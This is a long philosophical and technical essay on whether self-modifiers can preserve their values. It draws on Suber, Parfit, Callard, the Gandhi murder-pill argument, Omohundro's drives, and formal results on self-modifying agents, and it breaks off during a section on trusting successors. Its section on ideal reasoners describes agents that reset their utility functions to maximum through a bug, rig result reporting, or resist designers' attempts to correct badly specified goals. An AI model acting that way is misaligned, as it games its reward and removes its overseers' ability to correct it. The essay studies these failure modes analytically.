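# Can people keep their values while changing their own minds, using only introspection and careful reasoning?

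## The question and the argument behind it

Self-modification is a deliberate change that a person makes to her own desires, emotions, character or thinking. People already practise mild forms of it when they train themselves out of a bad temper, take a drug for anxiety, or join a group whose habits they want to adopt. Philosophers and writers on future technology also imagine a much stronger form, in which someone edits her own brain directly. Both forms raise the question of whether a person who alters her own mind often or deeply enough will keep her values. Her values here are the things she cares about for their own sake and would stand by on reflection.

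The careful self-modifier is a hypothetical woman who owns such an editing tool and wants to become more capable. She would like to learn languages faster, concentrate for longer and stop being afraid of her employer. She also cares about honesty and about her brother, and does not want to give up either for a better memory. Before each change, she examines her own mind, works out what the change would do, and goes ahead only if she is satisfied that it will not alter what she cares about. Afterwards she looks inward again to check whether it did.

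What she wants to avoid is value drift: change in her values that she did not intend and would not have approved. The definition leaves room for growth. If she sets out to care more about strangers and comes to do so, her values have changed without drifting. (Philosophers offer rival standards for when someone still has "the same" values, and the answer to the whole question depends partly on which of them one picks.)

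### Dials, sliders and cells

How risky self-modification looks depends a good deal on the tool. In an online forum discussion about self-modifying AI systems, a participant who thought ordinary caution would be enough asked a more worried one whether they would trust themselves with the key to human self-modification. The worried participant replied that it depended on the key. A dial for IQ was probably acceptable, and so were dials for the strength of various motivations, though turning those beyond the normal range would carry real risk. Rules for moving cells around in one's body or changing their properties were probably not acceptable, because the person writing the rules could not foresee their effects. The participant also guessed that turning up the IQ dial might raise the risk of brain cancer, as some genes that raise intelligence may do.

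The dial seems safe because its user can tell from its one label what will change. Mandik's *Sliders*, a piece of philosophical fiction written as a letter from the future, develops a richer version of the same idea. People in the story have brain implants that show them a numbered scale for any mood or trait, and they move the marker by an act of will. Someone a little sad, at 40 out of 100, moves herself up to 60. Someone about to ask for a raise sets her courage at 70, decides that this is too much swagger, settles on 67, and then keeps adjusting between 63 and 72 as the conversation turns. It is hard to think of better conditions for careful self-modification, since she feels each change at once and can reverse it at once.

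Things still go wrong in the story. A test subject whose willpower slider is set near 100 has a whim to walk across North America, sets off without proper shoes, and dies of the injuries, because the ordinary weakness of will that would have stopped anyone else is gone. The slider worked as labelled, but nobody had considered how a great deal of willpower would combine with a passing whim. Other users turn down revulsion and remorse, which are among the feelings that would have made them stop. Hackers split each slider into four finer ones, then split those, until no word in any language describes what a given slider controls. By that point, I think the slider has become the cell editor again, because it gives the user precise control over something she cannot describe to herself.

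This shows that disaster is possible even with a clear label, instant feedback and an easy way to undo the change, and that the place to look for trouble is in the effects the label leaves out. It is not evidence about real implants.

### Suber's essay

Suber (2002) treated the question earlier and more systematically in *Saving Machines From Themselves*, which opens by asking readers whether they would trust themselves with the power to modify their own deep structure. Suber, then a philosopher at Earlham College, wrote the essay for a volume that fell through and put it online in November 2001. His main subject is paternalism, or limiting people's freedom for their own good, and he asks whether anyone may stop an intelligent machine from reprogramming itself. He chose machines because he expected them to get precise tools for changing themselves before humans did. He thought humans would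 face the same questions once their own tools were precise enough.

Suber distinguishes the depth of a change from the precision of the tool that makes it. Caffeine makes a shallow change, while gaining the ability to believe anything at will would take a deep one. Brain surgery can make very deep changes but is crude, whereas a program that rewrites its own code can make deep changes with perfect precision. Someone with a precise tool may still not know where to apply it, and Suber thought it very likely that people would get the tool long before the knowledge, because manipulating parts of a brain is easier than understanding one. For example, a machine could probably work out in reasonable time how to enlarge its own memory, but to make its jokes funnier it would have to rely mostly on trial and error, which would be about as safe as trial and error in brain surgery.

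Suber's most useful contribution to this question is a pattern he calls "desire surfing". A machine wants A and revises its code to get it, but as a side effect it comes to want B. It then revises its code to get B and comes to want C. Suber sees no reason why the series should ever stop, or why every new desire should be acceptable by the machine's earlier standards. The machine might start by trying to become less narcissistic and end up willing to use violence for its own ends.

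Yet the machine consented to every step. That settles much of the matter for Suber, who asks when bystanders may interfere and concludes that they may not, so long as the steps are consensual and only the machine itself is at stake. He points out that plenty of sane adults are glad to have become something their younger selves would have deplored, though he allows in a note that consent might not count if the desire behind it came only from amateur self-surgery. But consent doesn't show that values survive, because a person can agree to every step and still become someone they would have found abhorrent at the start.

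Suber's machine drifts because each revision has an unforeseen side effect on its desires. The careful self-modifier can reply that she checks for such side effects before and after each revision. Whether desire surfing can happen to her depends on whether her checks miss any.

### The optimistic view

Some people think that someone good enough at introspection would notice unwanted changes in her values. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay of June 2026, claims that "value stability scales with introspection". It is part of a series that proposes raising human intelligence with brain-computer implants, as a less dangerous course than building a superintelligent AI. The essay argues that people can steer what happens in their own minds because they can observe it, though few try and even fewer draw on neuroscience or evolutionary psychology. On this view, someone who did, and who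 also became more intelligent, would perceive her own mental states more finely and understand better how they work, which would give her more control over how her values changed.

This hope is reasonable, and it explains why many people find the careful self-modifier's position comfortable. Her growing ability ought to make her a better judge of the next change. But both key terms in the slogan have special senses. "Introspection" includes felt perceptions of one's own mind and the neuroscientific and social models that help to interpret them. "Value stability" is narrower than one would guess. It means roughly a person's propensity to carry out a drastic action that secures a long period in which humanity can work out what it wants, with as little tampering with human culture as possible. This definition doesn't cover personal attachments, so a person could stop loving her brother and still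 count as perfectly stable.

The essay is also more qualified than its slogan suggests. It says that typical people are bad at holding on to their values when they are newly powerful. It describes a depressed person who knows she wants to enjoy the things she used to enjoy but doesn't know how. It offers no tools for dealing with harmful patterns of thought that nobody can predict. It recommends choosing candidates with long records of helping others, interviewing their friends and relatives, and enhancing people in groups so that no individual goes off in a strange direction. These precautions are sensible, but none of them relies on the candidate's own introspection. The essay's central claim, that stability rises with introspection, is a conjecture for which it presents no measurements.

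One reader's comment on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* comes closer to the careful self-modifier's procedure. The commenter suggests that there is probably no formula for becoming more capable while keeping the same character, so people have to keep thinking about each proposed change as it comes. In the commenter's view, each new version of a person should keep mostly the same structure, with small parts added or replaced one at a time.

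### The stepwise argument

Put care and small steps together and the result is an argument that the whole series of changes will be safe. Nobody in these discussions lays it out formally. It needs five premises:

1. She knows what her present values are.
2. She can foresee what a proposed change will do to her.
3. Her reasoning about the change is sound.
4. She can tell afterwards whether the change went as she foresaw.
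5. If each step is good enough, so is the series.

If all five hold, she can keep changing herself for as long as she likes without losing her values. This report calls this reasoning the stepwise argument.

The first three premises support prior endorsement, the approval that she gives before a change. Each can fail while the others hold. A woman may believe that she cares about her brother's happiness when she mostly wants his admiration, and so protect the wrong value. Another may know her values perfectly but have no idea how a rule about cells will affect them. The tools differ so much because foresight looks easy with a labelled dial and hopeless with the cell editor. Sound reasoning can also fail in a subtle way, which the worried participant in the forum discussion described. A reasoner might think that a change affects only its future actions, and rely on its later self to notice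 and correct any bad results, without realising that the change will also stop the later self from being disappointed by them.

The fourth premise is that mistakes can be noticed and undone, and the two people in that discussion differed most over how far to rely on it. The more confident one thought a mistaken change would usually just make a person worse at things, so she would notice and undo it, and wouldn't need to be certain beforehand. The other doubted that this works when the change affects how she evaluates changes. Their disagreement is about which kind of mistake is typical, because a later review will catch errors that make her worse at things but may miss errors that alter her judgment. Suber adds a worse possibility, that a mistake leaves the machine too ignorant or impaired to understand the damage, let alone repair it.

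When she looks back, being content with the result is too weak a test. Suber remarks in another of his notes that if someone makes you vile and also makes you like it, you will consent retroactively. Later endorsement, the approval a person gives after a change, therefore cannot replace the comparison that premise 4 requires between what happened and what she had foreseen.

Premise 5 looks like common sense and is the easiest to overlook. If "good enough" means that a step does no damage to her values, then a series of such steps does none either, but no real check can guarantee that a step is harmless. A careful person can usually say only that a change is very probably fine, or that any loss is too slight to matter, and neither assurance obviously carries over from one step to a thousand. The forum discussion contains a version of this worry, in which each change may seem worth making but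 the policy of accepting changes at that level of certainty leads to disaster.

Besides its five premises, the argument assumes that she cares more about keeping her values than about whatever tempts her to let one go. Part of the argument's appeal is that this seems almost automatic, since a person who does not want to kill has every reason to refuse a pill that would make her want to. Suber is less sure that people work this way. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. An alcoholic may want a drink and also want to stop wanting it. Suber argues that if she could edit herself, the stronger of these two desires would determine what she changed. If the craving is stronger, she may leave it alone, or she may delete the guilt that stands in its way. The stepwise argument therefore applies primarily to someone whose wish to stay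 true to her values already outweighs the desires that compete with it.

### What "alone" rules out

The question is whether introspection and careful reasoning alone would be enough for people to keep their values while changing their own minds. Introspection here means learning about one's own mind by attending to it, without instruments or other people's reports. Some writers use the word more broadly. *Introspection*, a topic page on an internet forum, defines it as critically examining one's own thoughts, beliefs and reasoning processes, which includes a good deal of reasoning. It is better to keep introspection and reasoning separate, because a person can reason flawlessly from a false impression of herself.

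On this understanding, the careful self-modifier may use any tool to make a change and may know as much general science as anyone, but she may not use a device to read her own mind. She therefore loses the numerical display, the most reassuring part of Mandik's sliders. Without it, he suggests, a person asked to rate her mood out of 100 would feel that she was guessing, and could perhaps manage five grades from extremely sad to extremely happy. She can still move the slider from 60 to 65, but she has no good way to tell that she has done so.

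She also may not get help from other people, whether doctors, friends or fellow experimenters. She may not use stored copies of herself to try a change first or to let an earlier self reverse it. Nor may she use precommitment, an arrangement made now that limits what her later self can choose. Suber lists several for his machines, such as a "living will" that authorises others to restore an earlier version, or a change that expires by itself after a set time. His older example is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he listened to the sirens.

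The question excludes precommitment, even though the person arranges it herself, because precommitment can still work when her judgement fails, and the stepwise argument claims that her judgement will not fail. For example, a drinker who pours away every bottle in the house will have nothing there to drink on an evening when her judgement fails.

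## What it means to keep the same values

A person who modifies her own mind can't check whether she has lost any values unless she knows what would count as losing one. This is hard to settle because the word "want" covers several attitudes besides valuing, and because people who agree about what she cares about now can disagree about whether she still cares about it after the change.

### Wanting and valuing

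People want many things only as a means to something else. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to a book about AI, gives the example of wanting to give your sister penicillin to save her life. If the doctor found that penicillin would not work, you would no longer want to give it to her, but you would still want to save her as much as before.

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, separates wanting something for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. It gives an agent a utility function U, which assigns each possible outcome o a number for how much the agent likes it. The agent then ranks each action a by its expected utility, which is the sum over all outcomes of P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome. New information changes the probabilities but not U. Someone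 who learns that the shop has run out of orange juice has less reason to drive there but likes orange juice as much as before. For such an agent, keeping the same values would mean keeping the same U.

People can come to value a means for its own sake without deciding to. The supplement describes someone who drives to the shop only because she needs groceries. After a hundred trips she has grown fond of the route and loves it a little for itself, and when she moves to another city she is sad that she will never drive it again. Someone carefully changing her own mind could overlook this kind of attachment, because she will treat means as replaceable. If she still thinks of the drive as a way of getting groceries, she will swap it for something quicker and believe that she has lost nothing. The supplement makes a related point about curiosity. A mind with an impulse to find things out, but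 no fondness for that impulse, might reasonably replace it with a calculation of what each piece of information is worth. Humans happen to love curiosity for itself, so they would lose something they value if they made the same replacement.

Values also differ from desires about one's own desires. Suber borrowed the distinction between wanting and wanting to want from Frankfurt, who set it out in a 1971 paper on free will. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt gave special importance to second-order volitions, which are wishes that a particular desire be the one that moves one to act. For example, two addicts might both want the drug and also want to abstain. The unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does, while the "wanton" addict does not care which desire does. Frankfurt thought that nobody could be a person without second-order volitions.

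Wanting to want something is good evidence that a person values it, but not proof. A student may want her desire to concentrate to win out only because she has an exam on Friday, and by Saturday that volition will have lapsed. Someone who enjoys a rival's failures but wishes he didn't has two conflicting desires, and the fact that one is about the other doesn't show which he would stand by on reflection.

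Some apparent changes in values are really changes in belief. In a short set of working notes, Brewer distinguishes factual correction from conceptual clarification, in which a person cares about something and then learns that she was confused about what counts as an example of it. Changes in the values themselves may be shallow, such as coming to like jazz, or deep. Brewer suspects that changes to people's most basic values are very rare. This is a guess, but if true, it would reassure people who want to change their own minds carefully.

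### Four standards

Even if someone can separate her values from everything else, there are at least four ways to decide whether the person she later becomes has kept them.

- Same content: the later person cares for their own sake about the same things, and about as much.
- Prior endorsement: the earlier person approved of the values that the later person has, or would have approved if someone had described them to her accurately.
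- Later endorsement: the later person, looking back, approves of the values she now has.
- Idealised self: the later person's values match those that the earlier person would have reached if she had known more and thought better.

A man grows up thinking that slavery is no concern of his because the slaves are not his own people, but years later he thinks it matters a great deal. The supplement treats this as a change in whom he ultimately cares about, and not just in his strategy or predictions. On that description, the content of his values has changed. His younger self would not have approved, but he approves now, and his younger self might well have approved too if he had known more about slaves' lives and imagined them vividly. If instead he valued fairness to people all along and was confused about who counted, he has gone through what Brewer calls conceptual clarification, and the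 content of his values has not changed. Whether a value survived can therefore depend on how abstractly one describes it, and there may be no fact about him that makes one description right.

### The music learner

Another man finds classical music dull but takes a class because he wants to love it. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls him an aspirant, someone working to acquire a value they don't yet have. If he succeeds, he will gain a value without necessarily losing any. Prior endorsement is harder to apply here, because he approves of loving music before he knows what there is to love.

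Callard argues that people can endorse only what they already value. Suppose a woman has exactly three values. If she asks whether one of them is worth having, she relies on that value to answer. If she sets it aside and asks whether someone with only the other two ought to have it, she learns about someone else. She may notice that valuing some fourth thing would make her more consistent, but she can judge that she ought to value it without yet valuing it.

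Callard also adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson, a sceptic about self-creation. If the learner's love of music follows from what he valued before, he is only working out the implications of who he already was. If it has no rational connection with his earlier values, he did not bring it about himself. Callard answers that the later self sets the standard. The learner's present desires still cause the change in the ordinary way, but they succeed or fail by the standards of the music lover he is trying to become, whom he understands a little better as he goes on.

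The music learner can endorse the taste he is working towards only in outline, whereas someone who joins a gym for her health already appreciates the value of a taste for exercise and can endorse it fully in advance. Callard's view also suggests that later approval deserves some weight when a person has worked towards it with growing understanding, as the music learner has.

### The Russian nobleman

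Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who fears losing his values, in a passage that Beck (1989) quotes in full in *Parfit and the Russians*. A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that only a corrupted later self is left. He does eventually lose them and asks her to revoke the document, and she refuses.

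The older man's values have changed in content. His younger self disapproved of the change in advance, while the older man presumably approves. It is much less clear whether the young man would still have disapproved if he had known more. The older man could claim that experience had taught him about land and peasants, and the younger could claim that the prospect of wealth had corrupted his older self.

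Parfit sided with the wife. He held that a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections, which come in degrees. When these weaken enough, one can speak of an earlier and a later self, and only the self who received a promise can release the person who made it. Beck replies that on this view one self cannot bind another by a promise either, so the young man had no right to sign away land that his later self would inherit. The older man also keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, and his wife made her promise to her husband, "not only to the socialist aspect of him". Beck's objection suggests a limit on the role of prior endorsement. One can use the earlier self's approval to measure whether values survived without granting him the right to rule the later self.

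The Russian's case also resembles that of the man who came to oppose slavery. Suppose the second man, when young, had worried that sentimental people might change his mind, and had signed a deed to stop his older self from freeing anyone. His claim on his wife's loyalty would have been as good as the Russian's. Many people will side with the young Russian and against the young man who tolerated slavery. They cannot justify this by who approved of what, and when, because the cases match in those respects. They must be relying on what they think each man would have believed with better understanding, or on their own opinions of slavery and land reform.

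### The contented drug taker

Finally, suppose a woman's brother has stopped speaking to her and she takes a drug to ease the distress. The drug makes her content with everything, including his silence, and she no longer wants him back. She had wanted to stop hurting and would have refused the drug if she had known she would stop caring, but now she is glad she took it. Even if she had wanted exactly this result, which would satisfy prior endorsement, many people would still feel something had gone wrong.

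| Case | Same content | Prior endorsement | Later endorsement | Idealised self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man who comes to oppose slavery | No, unless he always valued fairness to people | No | Yes | Probably |
| Music learner | Nothing lost, one value added | Yes, in outline | Yes | Probably |
| Russian nobleman | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Contented drug taker | No | No | Yes | Probably not |

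All four people meet the later-endorsement standard, as Suber's remark about retroactive consent suggests they would. The same-content and prior-endorsement standards differ mainly on the music learner, and prior endorsement seems the better guide there, since he got what he asked for. Only the idealised-self standard clearly separates the opponent of slavery from the drug taker, as most people would want, but it is hard to say who the idealised self is.

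### What an idealised self would value

The standard comes from idealising subjectivism, the view that something is valuable to a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of improvement, such as learning all the relevant facts, imagining them vividly, or removing her inconsistencies. This explains how she can be mistaken about what to value even if there are no values out in the world for her to discover. One philosopher who had long held the view as his best guess came to doubt that it could supply an authoritative standard, for reasons that also raise problems for value preservation.

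He begins with an imaginary robot that values only paperclips and has this goal written in one place in its program. Engineers could give it vastly more knowledge, leave the goal alone, and confirm that the smarter robot still had the same goal. Human values aren't stored separately like this. They are tangled up with beliefs and habits of thought, and the point of imagining an idealised self was to find out what those values are. Nobody can require the process of improvement to leave a person's values unchanged, because there is no record of them to compare with the result.

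Different processes may then give different results. The order in which someone reads books or meets people can affect where she ends up, and some influences are hard to classify. The philosopher imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and errors of logic, that reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may call its effect brainwashing until she reads it herself, after which she will call it insight. It is unclear whether her idealised self should read it. Knowing all the facts would also require a mind far beyond any human one. He pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He cannot tell whether it has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

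If each person chose her own process of improvement, she would have to rely on her present preferences about processes, which may conflict. If those preferences had the final word, she could never be mistaken about them. Letting her idealised self choose instead is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. A bad process can also produce a self who approves of it. A skilled brainwasher could make a woman love paperclips and remember the brainwashing as her enlightenment, so the idealised self's approval has the same weakness as later endorsement. More checking does not obviously help. If ten copies of someone thought for a thousand years, with ten more reviewing each step, one could still ask why a hundred copies should not have thought for longer.

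His remaining objection is that the view makes people too passive, because it treats their values as already fixed. Suppose a woman reached the ideal state and asked what she should do. According to the view, she should do whatever she would do in that state, but she is already in it and hasn't decided, so at some point she has to choose. He thinks people have the same freedom before reaching that state. When a friend was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be a villain, the philosopher answered that the friend could reject that self and the process that produced it.

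The best reply gives up the idea of a single idealised self. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, yet some men are bald. Similarly, the many improved versions of a person might disagree about a lot, but if nearly all of them reject torturing cats, then torturing cats would be a mistake for her. The philosopher grants much of this. One of his readers added that she could defer to a slightly better-placed self instead of a perfected one, and let that self judge the next improvement, though this relies on a sequence of approved steps.

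The reply works when nearly all the well-informed versions of a person agree. It probably rules out the drug taker's contentment, and it may justify the change in the man who came to oppose slavery. It is much less useful for the nobleman, because some well-informed versions of him might stay socialist while others might not.

### Whether understanding changes values

An idealised self knows more than the actual person, and a careful self-modifier will also know more than she did before if her changes work. An essay about minds in general describes a dilemma about whether a mind can gain a lot of new understanding without changing its values. If she fully absorbs the new understanding and starts to think in its terms, she has to restate her values in those terms, because her values concern the possibilities she can conceive of. There may be several equally faithful ways to do this. If she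 instead keeps the new understanding separate, like a specialist whose advice she takes without following the reasoning, something she cannot check will direct part of her behaviour, and it may conflict with what she wants.

A missionary who has devoted her life to saving souls might come to believe that there are no souls. She could then care about people's character instead, or about their happiness. Either would preserve part of her old value, but that value does not determine which she should choose.

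Understanding is also useful for purposes other than the one that led someone to seek it. Scientists studied radioactive materials out of curiosity and hope for abundant energy, and what they learned made nuclear weapons possible. Similarly, a woman who learns to read faces to comfort people also becomes better at manipulating them, so she may start acting on a desire that she was once too clumsy to satisfy.

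The argument shows that a large gain in understanding can force someone to decide what her values now mean, and that she may make this decision without noticing. It does not prove that understanding must change values. The essay uses "values" for almost any way in which part of a mind controls the rest of it or the world, so even a thermostat is a borderline case. It is hardly surprising that learning changes values in this broad sense. The essay also discusses a way to avoid this problem, which is to act on new understanding only where its predictions have a clear meaning in the old terms. A person who did that would be safer but would leave much of what she had learned unused.

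### The case for letting values drift

Some people doubt that anyone should try to keep their values at all. One forum essay argues that a value is a habit of judging certain kinds of action good, not a thing a person possesses, and that such habits depend on circumstances. Its author suspects that people resist letting their values drift mainly because they are attached to their present judgements and afraid of change. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, sometimes worry that they will care less as they get older. The author would let their values drift, and points out that most people would be troubled to see racists arranging incentives to keep one another racist.

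A critic replied that every value has a history that could have gone differently. If that were a reason not to protect a value, no value would deserve protection, not even the wish to avoid causing needless suffering. The claim that such values are not worth protecting is also a value judgement, which someone with other values can reject. The author answered that the essay only described resistance to drift as strange and made no claim about what anyone ought to do. That is hard to reconcile with the advice to let altruists drift. The critic's argument is stronger, because an account of how values form does not by itself show that people should stop guarding them.

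Another participant in the same discussion thought that changing one's mind because of a new moral argument should not count as drift, but changing it because a cosmic ray had altered one's brain should. People who welcome drift may mostly be thinking of changes caused by arguments. Someone else observed that ordinary people have only a weak practical reason to guard their goals, because their future values have very little effect on the world. That reason grows stronger as a person becomes more powerful, and the careful self-modifier is trying to become more capable.

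### The standard for judging evidence

Brewer asks "by whose lights" a change in values is good. For someone carefully changing her own mind, the relevant standard is the values she holds before the change, because she is the one deciding whether to go ahead. The later sections therefore judge the evidence by prior endorsement: a person has kept her values if her earlier self, given an accurate description of what she would come to care about, would have approved. She does not need to know how the new value feels from inside, so the music learner counts as having kept her values. Whether anyone can choose well for a self with different values is a separate problem of foresight.

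The prior endorsement standard has drawbacks. It implies that the man who came to oppose slavery lost his values, though the change was good, and that a woman who deliberately took a drug to stop loving her brother would have kept hers. But it fits the definition of value drift, allows for growth that a person wants, and can in principle be tested by asking the person before the change, whereas nobody can interview an idealised self. Researchers can easily ask people afterwards whether they are glad they changed, but measuring changes in what they care about is more informative. Such a change counts as drift only if they would have objected to it beforehand.

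## Why an ideal reasoner would keep its goals, and what the proofs assume

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He knows what the pill does, and he refuses it. *Preference stability*, a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, explains that he refuses because he expects that taking the pill would lead him to commit murders, and he already regards those deaths as bad. In an early version of the case, from a draft for a book on global catastrophic risks, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2006) turns down such a pill himself.

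The argument is that anyone who reasons well enough about consequences already has a motive to keep their goals. It doesn't depend on Gandhi's loyalty to his principles or his strength of character. If it is right, the careful self-modifier's wish to protect her values needs no special explanation.

### The murder pill in numbers

An ideal reasoner evaluates its options with the utility function it has at the time of choosing. Suppose Gandhi's utility function subtracts one point for each person killed, and he expects to kill ten people if he takes the pill. Refusing scores 0 and taking it scores −10, so he refuses. The pill would make his utility function add a point for each killing, so his later self would score the same ten deaths at +10. If Gandhi used that later function to choose, he would compare 0 with +10 and take the pill.

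This doesn't mean that Gandhi should keep his goals at any price. erratio, a contributor to the same forum, asks about a case in which only Gandhi could kill a researcher who is about to complete a hostile AI. Suppose the machine has an even chance of killing 1,000 people. Refusing the pill now costs 500 expected deaths, while taking it costs the researcher and the ten others, so Gandhi's present goal tells him to give that goal up. (If he cares about never killing anyone himself, and not about the number of deaths, he still refuses.)

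His refusal also depends on knowing what the pill does. If a memory pill had a one in a hundred chance of turning him into the same murderer, the expected loss would be 0.1 points, so he should take it if a better memory would let him save one life. His reasoning would be correct even if the pill then made him a murderer.

One critic of the argument proposes a harder choice, in which a pill would greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence but might also change what he wants, in ways he could work out only after taking it. He has no good estimates on which to base the decision. Someone carefully changing their own mind is much closer to this position than to the original one, in which Gandhi knows the pill's one relevant effect in advance. LessWrong concedes that less advanced reasoners may similarly not understand which changes to themselves lead to which outcomes. Such a reasoner would like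 to improve itself without losing its goals but couldn't tell which improvements were safe.

The original pill also does all its damage in one dose. In the forum post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Gandhi refuses that dose even for $1 million. The post then describes a series of one-per-cent doses, which are harder to refuse.

### Omohundro's generalisation

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, extended the Gandhi argument to almost any system that pursues goals. A "drive" here is a tendency a system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He argued that systems able to improve themselves would clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions, and protect those functions from modification. A goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. This holds whatever the goal is, so an agent that cares only about making paperclips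 has as much reason as Gandhi to refuse a pill that would change its goal.

Omohundro wrote "almost" because he thought some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions. An agent can have reason to do so when others can partly see what it wants. Blackmailers avoid people who are known to enjoy revenge, so someone who doesn't enjoy it might gain by learning to.

Even where the argument holds, it shows only that an ideal reasoner would want to keep its goals. The reasoner could still lose them by mistake, just as Gandhi could want to keep his goals and still swallow the wrong pill because someone had mislabelled the bottle.

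### A proof that goals survive

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this informal argument into theorems and looked for cases where it fails. At each time step in their model, the agent acts on the world and also chooses either the policy (a complete rule for acting) or the utility function that it will use at the next step. It then observes what happens. Each step brings between 0 and 1 units of utility, and the agent multiplies future utility by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for every step of delay. Its total discounted utility is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

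They compared three agents that evaluate their plans in different ways.

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to adopt a function that gives full marks to everything, because this guarantees the maximum score whatever happens.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if it would go on using its present policy. It sees no difference between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, so it may ruin itself by accident.
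- A realistic agent scores the future with its present utility function and predicts its later actions from the policy it will actually have by then. Only this agent reliably keeps acting on its original goals.

The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can type a command that resets its utility function so that every outcome has maximum utility. A hedonistic agent types the command and loses interest in chess, but a realistic agent declines because it foresees that its later self would win fewer games.

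People can make both kinds of mistake. A woman who takes a drug because it will make her content, no matter what she will then be content with, evaluates it as the hedonistic agent would. The reasoner in the forum discussion, who left bad results for a later self to correct, resembles the ignorant agent.

The proof for the realistic agent resembles the stepwise argument. Suppose the agent's first choice, which includes its policy for the second step, is the best possible by its original utility function. If that policy would lead to a less than optimal choice in some situation that might arise, the agent could have made a better first choice, which contradicts the supposition. So the agent's second choice is also the best possible by that function, and the same reasoning covers every later step. Premise 5, that a series of good enough steps is itself good enough, therefore holds when "good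 enough" means that every choice is the best one.

Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one optimal agent would leave itself unmodified. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues is stronger in one way, because it covers every optimal agent, including those that pick at random between equally good options. These agents may still modify themselves, for instance to think faster, as long as they keep acting equally well by their original goals in the situations they actually reach.

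The guarantee assumes that the agent always chooses perfectly and knows how each modification would affect its later choices. It also assumes that the agent neither gains nor loses utility from the act of modifying itself, and that the world does not respond to the mere fact that it did so. The theorem does not cover tampering with evidence. The chess player might keep its goal but rig the program that reports the results, much as a woman might still care whether her brother is happy but stop asking him.

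Everitt and colleagues also point out drawbacks of realistic agents. If the designers specified the original goal badly, the agent would resist their attempts to correct it. An agent meant to learn gradually what to value might modify itself to stop learning. Perfect goal preservation also protects bad values. If the man who thought slavery was no concern of his had been a realistic agent whose goals reflected that view, he would have taken care never to become someone who opposed slavery.

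### Reasoners that make small mistakes

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) tests mathematically whether an almost perfect reasoner would come close to keeping its goals. It adds four imperfections to the model, each within a fixed limit. An agent might choose slightly worse actions than the best available, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too steeply.

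How much harm self-modification can do depends on how the agent is imperfect. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor can lose no more with the power to modify itself than it could without it. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the maximum total discounted utility is 10. An agent whose utility function is never off by more than ε = 0.01 loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2. If its beliefs are off by at most 0.01, the bound is 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), or about 1.65. That is a sizeable loss from a small error, but it doesn't grow with time, because the agent still rejects any modification that looks harmful by its own slightly mistaken standards.

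The danger arises when the agent chooses imperfectly. Suppose its choice at the first step can fall short of the best total by up to ε. The agent discounts a loss at step t by γ^(t−1), so the actual loss at that step can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1) without the discounted loss exceeding ε. This bound grows exponentially with t until it reaches the most the agent could lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the figures are as follows.

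| Step | Largest possible loss of future value, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 21 | 0.8 |
| 41 | 6.8 |
| 45 | 10 |

By step 45 the agent could have turned itself into something that achieves nothing it originally wanted, even though it gave up at most 0.1 when it made the choice that led there. An equally careless agent that could not modify itself would never fall more than 0.1 short, because it could not hand control to a worse version of itself.

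The figures depend heavily on how much the agent discounts the future. If γ is 0.99, the possible loss at step 45 is only about 0.16, out of a maximum of 100. Tětek and colleagues also point out that someone who truly cared less about distant events would not mind the large losses, because they come at times that hardly matter to her. The losses are a problem for an agent that cares about the distant future and discounts it only because long-term planning is hard. An example is a woman who wants to still love her brother in thirty years, but thinks mostly about the next few months when she considers a change.

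These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues show that such an agent may deteriorate exponentially, but they say that not every such agent will. They assume that it can make any modification at any time, that nobody outside can correct it, and that its errors stay under a fixed ceiling instead of varying at random. They suspect that more realistic models would give similar results over long periods, but they haven't proved it.

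Tětek and colleagues doubt that knowing how error-prone it is and becoming more cautious would necessarily protect an agent, because its deliberation about its own errors is subject to the same errors. This is a serious objection to relying on care alone, since being more careful means doing more of the same reasoning.

For the stepwise argument, the result suggests that faulty reasoning about changes (premise 3) is more dangerous than a slightly mistaken idea of one's values (premise 1). But it is weaker evidence about premise 1 than it seems, because the agent's mistaken utility function stays the same, while a person who examines her values before every change may misread them differently each time. The result provides almost no evidence about premise 2, because the agent's false beliefs are about the world and it always knows exactly which policy it is adopting.

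### Certifying a successor

Someone who makes herself more intelligent can't know in detail what her later self will decide, or she would already be that intelligent. An agent must therefore be able to trust a successor whose decisions it can't predict, by relying on general facts about how the successor reasons. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the Vingean Principle. In the paper's definition, an agent trusts its successor if it would not prefer to modify that successor given the chance.

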